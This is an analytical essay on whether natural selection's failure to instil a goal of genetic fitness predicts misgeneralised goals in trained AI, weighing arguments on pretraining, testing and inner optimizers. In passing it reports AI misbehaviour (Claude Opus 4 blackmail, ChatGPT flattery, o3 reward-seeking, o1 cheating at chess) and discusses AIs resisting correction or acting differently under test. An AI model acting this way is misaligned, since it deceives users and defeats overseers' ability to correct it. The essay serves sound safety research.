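Human drives evolved long before anyone had the concept of genetic fitness, so genes could not attach a motive to that concept. Language models learn concepts first. Pretraining gives them concepts of honesty, kindness, consent and even genetic fitness before developers start reinforcement learning. Training can then strengthen the connection between one of these concepts and the model's actions, whereas natural selection could only tie motives to crude signals such as sweetness.

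The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* takes comfort from the fact that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, in which it learns to solve problems by copying the steps that people take. RL then steers the model, often with a penalty for straying far from its pretrained behaviour. The optimist would worry far more about a system that learned all its abilities from reward, because it could have learned any trick that earned reward.

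The pessimist answers that if a good future depends on getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, only about one possibility in 10³⁰ will do, and shaping behaviour through training might supply only a few of those bits. But the number of bits needed depends on what the network already represents. Describing honesty from scratch might take thousands of bits, while picking it out of a thousand concepts that a pretrained network already has might take only about 10. Nobody has measured either number for a real model.

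Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can represent a concept without being motivated by it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that you don't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Another of their pages, *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, distinguishes the machinery for being one person from the machinery for predicting many. In pretraining, a model has to continue a nurse's letter and a fraudster's email equally well, so the loss creates no pressure to adopt the nurse's aims.

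*Human Values Are Contingent*, also from the book's website, suggests why people were different. It suggests that early humans had to predict one another and, because their brains were much alike, could guess what a neighbour felt by running their own brain as if they were the neighbour. The pretence leaks into real feeling, so you wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. A network starts with no pain and no humanlike brain to use as a template, so it has to learn about people from the outside. Just as a robot arm works without blood, the network may predict people well without sympathy.

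Yudkowsky and Soares present this story as a guess and admit it is oversimplified. If it is right, sympathy is unlikely to arise in a model as a by-product of prediction. But developers can train for considerate behaviour directly.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue that models do pick up human drives. They go through a list of bad AI behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence of alien drives, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, antisemitic posts by Grok and flattery by ChatGPT. People do all of these things, so Barnett and his co-authors think the list fits human drives better than alien ones.

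Both sides overstate the strength of this evidence, because a network trained on human text will tend to misbehave in ways that look human, whatever the cause. But the list does show that networks learn bad patterns as well as good ones from pretraining.

Ancestral humans could not aim at fitness, but a model that has learned the concept of a grader can aim at reward, as later versions of o3 seem increasingly to have done. Such a model follows its score more closely than any human follows fitness, but its developers still have a problem if the score rewards the wrong behavior.

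Even so, this is the best reason to expect AI training to go differently from human evolution, because it removes the main obstacle to people wanting fitness. But it doesn't determine which of the available concepts will guide the model.

### Testing and retraining

Developers can inspect an early version of a model and change its training, which natural selection cannot do with an animal. Barnett and colleagues credit this process with making language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and fixed the problems in later versions, without first having to find a general solution to alignment.

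Even an imperfect test helps a lot. Suppose that only 10 of every 100 training runs produce a model with the intended goal, and that a test catches 90% of the others. The 10 good models pass, along with 9 of the 90 bad ones, so a developer who retrains until a model passes has a 53% chance of getting a good one, up from 10%. A model that passes is still nearly as likely to be bad as good, because retraining until one passes also selects for bad goals that the test misses.

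The number of cases also limits testing. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million conversations a day would include about 300 failures. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

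Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection is that engineers can test an AI only before it is powerful enough to resist correction, but their methods have to work afterwards, on the first try. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between a helpless system and one that could take over the world. Microsoft is in that range, because nobody could easily shut it down but it could not easily defeat everyone else. If AIs pass through the same range, people will see them resist control in some circumstances and can correct them before the stakes rise. Barnett and colleagues expect the same of humans genetically engineered to be smarter over many generations.

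The book's appendix compares AIs to young dragons, which will roast their owners once mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That is fair, but their own example of engineered humans is also hypothetical. A slow transition gives developers more chances to notice a bad goal if the AI acts on it early, but fewer if the AI understands that acting early would get it corrected.

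One writer who prefers to compare AI training with learning within a lifetime, rather than with evolution, still doubts that developers' foresight is enough. The writer imagines an intelligent designer who built humans 100,000 years ago to have many descendants. She gave them sensible drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, tested them on the savannah and adjusted the details. She would still be surprised to find people exploring video games instead of their surroundings, or taking Ozempic to weaken the hunger she gave them. This is a good argument that choosing the reward on purpose doesn't solve the problem. But the designer stops watching people after the savannah tests, and developers would be in her position only if they let an AI operate for a long time without checking or retraining it.

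### Honesty as a shortcut

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the genome's small size is a reason to expect AI goals to misgeneralize more than human ones, though it is usually taken as a reason to expect the opposite. To lie only when it pays, you need to know who can check your story, who will talk to whom, and how much each of them would mind. Our ancestors needed to look honest long before they could work all this out, and their genomes had no room for a complete guide to lying, so they evolved a general dislike of lying as a simpler substitute. Similarly, they evolved to be good friends because that was the simplest way to make them look like good friends.

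A large network has more room to learn separate behaviors for separate situations. It could learn to admit mistakes to users who can run its code and gloss over them with users who can't, without learning any general attitude to honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even a training environment copied from hunter-gatherer life would not give an AI human friendship. They also doubt that evolution would produce human friendship again if it restarted from something like a jellyfish.

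The numbers partly support the argument that a network has more room than the genome for separate habits, and so is under less pressure to learn general rules. Based on Morris and colleagues' measurements, an 8-billion-parameter Llama can store an estimated 50 times the 75 megabytes of the human genome that selection seems to preserve. But its pretraining text contained about 1,500 times as much information as it could store, so pretraining also pushes the network to learn general rules instead of storing separate cases. The argument is stronger for RL, where the rewards supply only a few million bits and the network has plenty of room for a separate habit for every kind of task.

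The only experimental support so far is slight. It comes from the HalfCheetah simulation, in which compressed networks moved more normally than uncompressed ones. But a small genome is clearly not enough to produce kindness. Lions have small genomes too, and as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, they routinely kill other lions' cubs.

Narrow habits may also do less damage than a general drive. A model that flatters people only about their poetry has a flaw in one kind of conversation. The human taste for sweetness caused trouble because it was general and applied to foods that did not exist when it evolved. Many narrow habits would make mismatches more common, but each would affect fewer situations. A general planner that picked up one bad aim and pursued it everywhere would be more dangerous.

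### Building several parts at once

AI goals might also misgeneralize more than human ones because gradient descent changes all of a network's weights in every step, whereas a new mutation usually has to be useful by itself to spread. Training might therefore build structures whose parts are useful only in combination. These could include a mesa-optimizer, a system that searches for good actions by its own standard.

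An unfinished essay, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, replies that although the weights all change together, each slope shows how the loss would change if that weight alone moved. It would then be a coincidence if the separate changes added up to a coordinated structure.

A small example supports both sides. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by w₁ and then by w₂, and the right output is 1. If both weights are 0, changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Both slopes are therefore zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged, even though setting both to 1 would give the right output. If both weights start at 0.1, each has a small slope that grows as the other weight grows. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, the output rises from 0.01 to 0.9 in 17 steps.

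Gradient descent can therefore build parts that depend on each other if weak versions of all of them already exist, which is common in a large network with random starting weights. It gets no gradient toward a part that is useless until the others are complete. Natural selection can also build interdependent parts, since one mutation can have many effects and recombination can bring useful variants together. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that selection sometimes finds deeper tricks, because it can change how a whole organism grows, while gradient descent fills in the details of a fixed design. These differences give little reason to expect either process to produce more misgeneralized goals than the other.

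### How far deployment is from training

Human drives evolved on the savannah, and people who now live in cities still live among other people, eat food and raise children. The change could be larger for an AI. A model trained on exam questions and programming tasks might later manage a laboratory for months, work mostly with copies of itself, or gain the ability to stop its developers from retraining it. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk* points out that becoming more intelligent is itself a new situation, since it lets an agent pursue its old goals in new ways.

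Barnett and colleagues reply that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, often with new tools, and so far have rarely if ever caught a model plotting to kill everyone. Training data also describe far more places, jobs and disasters than any forager encountered, and developers can add examples of a new situation once they know about it.

This record is good evidence that a new tool or an unfamiliar request does not usually bring out a hidden, hostile goal. It is weaker evidence about whether a model's goals will stay the same when the model could defeat attempts to correct it, because today's models can seldom do that.

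Nobody has a common scale for comparing the change in humans' environment with AI's move from training to deployment. The most useful scale would measure how much more often two goals lead to different actions after the change than before it. If they did so in 1 of 10,000 training cases and do so in 1 of 10 cases after deployment, a mistake that training could hardly detect has become a thousand times more common. Whether that ratio is higher for AI than it was for humans depends on what people use AI for and how often they retrain it.

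### Pressure towards general algorithms

Some writers on LessWrong, an online forum, argue that evolution selected much more strongly for general-purpose thinking than gradient descent does. A mutation that affects the brain does so for a whole lifetime. By their estimate, a neuron in the human cortex fires about 240 million times in 50 years, so a gene that improves how neurons work together in general helps many times over. In pretraining, each weight acts once in predicting a token, and the update is an average of the changes that would improve individual predictions. If they are right, evolution would have favored inner optimizers, while gradient descent is more likely to produce a large collection of specific responses.

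*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* adds that an optimizer needs a loop, because it has to generate options and evaluate them one after another. A gene can build a circuit that runs as often as the animal needs it. A language model has to do all its work on a token in one pass through its layers, so it needs separate weights for each round of evaluation. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers, which Yudkowsky and Soares estimate allow about 500 sequential steps. Hubinger and colleagues had expected training to favour search because search can produce complicated behaviour compactly. But compactness matters most when computation is unlimited, as when a programmer lets a short program run all night. A network has a fixed amount of computation per token, and a search would use much of it.

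The essay is unfinished because its author came across a study that seemed to refute it, in which simplified one-layer networks learned to carry out a version of gradient descent within a single pass. The author later decided that this happened only with very particular training problems, and that inner optimizers should still be hard to find.

Critics first answer that each training step acts on a batch of examples. If a change improves the prediction for one example by 1 unit and worsens it for 999 others by 0.01 units each, the batch's total gets worse by about 9 units, and gradient descent moves the other way. Changes that help across many examples persist from batch to batch, while the rest mostly cancel out. One recent training method also discards gradients that disagree between samples.

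Their second answer is about RL. A model that reasons before it answers passes each new token back through the same weights, which gives it the loop that a single pass lacks. If a programming task takes a million tokens and is scored only at the end, each weight acts a million times before the score. That is only 240 times fewer than the estimate for a human neuron, whereas in pretraining the gap is a factor of 240 million. Some critics infer that reasoning models are a step in a dangerous direction, and they cite OpenAI's o1, which cheated at chess without being told to.

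Defenders of the original argument reply that a loop running through written reasoning is different from a search hidden inside a single forward pass. This matters in practice because developers can read the reasoning, although it doesn't always include everything that influences the model's output.

The argument has some force for pretraining but loses most of it for RL with long episodes. The number of times a weight is used before each score is also only a rough guide to how strongly training selects for general algorithms. Even over a long episode, training can favor simple, specific habits if they are enough to earn the reward. A general algorithm also need not have a bad goal, and developers are trying to build models that plan well and share their users' goals.

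### The dispute over the moral

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but doubts that the differences are "relevant to the morals I draw". In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call some of the differences important, warn against loose comparisons with biology, and think that the differences mostly make matters worse. They take from the comparison that both processes blindly adjust the inside of a system until its outward behaviour meets some requirement. This kind of process shaped humans, who came to care about friendship, love, family and children and hardly at all about genes.

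That lesson does not depend on evolution. In his answer to CuriousApe11, Byrnes makes the same point using only RL, saying that a model trained on a reward need not aim to maximize it, or even know what it is. He suggests using other examples if evolution brings too many unwanted associations.

Barnett and colleagues think evolution is the wrong comparison. Training a network resembles a human brain learning during a lifetime, since both change the connections that produce behaviour. They argue that, by this comparison, people largely get what they train for. A child raised in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

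Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would respond to an upbringing as a child does, because culture shapes people through brains that evolved in a particular way, and another species would have drawn different lessons from the same history. They add that even humans with similar brains end up with a wide range of values, which would worry an engineer who needed a reliable result. The moneylending example therefore shows that training can instil a specific value in a learner that is already disposed to absorb the views of those around it. Whether pretraining on human text creates a similar disposition is an open question, and experiments on models would answer it better than either comparison.

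Barnett and colleagues also call the book's theory unfalsifiable, because under it good behaviour by current models is only weak evidence about their motives. By the same reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The charge is fair when someone asserts a hidden, murderous goal without specific evidence. It doesn't apply to the general claim that a learned goal can differ from the score, which the CoinRun experiment tested and confirmed. The cookie example also relies on people's long experience of colleagues, and they have much less experience of how well a model's good behaviour predicts its later conduct.

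In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues against using human evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow its alignment. He attributes the jump in human abilities to culture, which let people pass on knowledge that had previously died with each brain. He says AI developers have no such waste left to eliminate, since they already put most of their computation into single large models that keep what they learn. He also resists attempts to "rescue" the analogy by applying it to other aspects of AI development.

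Mowshowitz objects in his *Response* that a development does not stop being evidence once someone has explained it. If it did, people would have to give up most arguments from past cases. He is right, but an explanation does change what the case is evidence for. If a bridge collapsed because of rust, that is a reason to inspect other steel bridges, but not to worry about stone ones. Pope has identified a cause of the human jump that is mostly missing from AI training, but he has not ruled out other causes of a similar jump in AI, such as AIs that do their own research.

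A 2026 LessWrong post makes the most sweeping criticism of the analogy with evolution. It accepts that the analogy could reasonably contribute to a best guess in 2005, when nobody had trained anything like today's models. It compares this to forecasting a war's casualties, where the average of past wars is a sensible starting point if you know nothing else, but almost any facts about the actual war should count for more. The post also argues that evolution's failure is uninformative because no genome could make every adult, whatever their surroundings, want something as abstract as genetic fitness. At most, the failure shows that developers could not specify a model's goals through its architecture and training settings alone, which none of them is trying to do.

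Commenters on the post reply that evolution was never part of the underlying argument. If all you know is that a system with many parameters achieves a low loss, you don't know how it does so and can't be sure what it will do in new situations. Evolution is one of several examples of this. The reply defends the argument but leaves little reason to use the analogy, because the other examples are experiments on trained networks, which are more relevant.

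The remaining disagreement is largely about whether developers can predict what a given training setup will produce. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks they should be able to, because aliens who studied ancestral humans could have foreseen that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be practically unpredictable. Experiments so far support each side in different conditions. Mingard and colleagues could estimate which solutions small image classifiers would most often reach, while in Geodesic's simulations, which of two equally rewarded strategies prevailed depended on the first few samples when both were equally likely at the start.

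The table gives the direction of each difference and how well the evidence supports it.

| Difference from human evolution | Effect on misgeneralization in AI | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients can correct a specific bad habit | Less | Strong for habits that appear in training, none for those that don't |
| Pretraining supplies human concepts before RL | Less, but it also makes reward-seeking possible | Strong that models have the concepts, weak on which ones will guide them |
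| Developers choose the data, test and retrain | Less | Strong for failures that tests reveal, disputed for AIs that could resist correction |
| A large network has room for many narrow habits | More mismatches, each affecting fewer situations | Weak: a plausible mechanism and one small experiment |
| All weights change in the same step | Possibly more | Very weak, since each slope treats the other weights as fixed |
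| Deployment may differ from training more than cities differ from the savannah | More | Plausible for AIs with much greater power, but nobody has measured it |
| A mutation has to pay off over a lifetime, while gradients improve single predictions | Less, if it means fewer inner optimizers | Disputed for pretraining, weak for long RL episodes |
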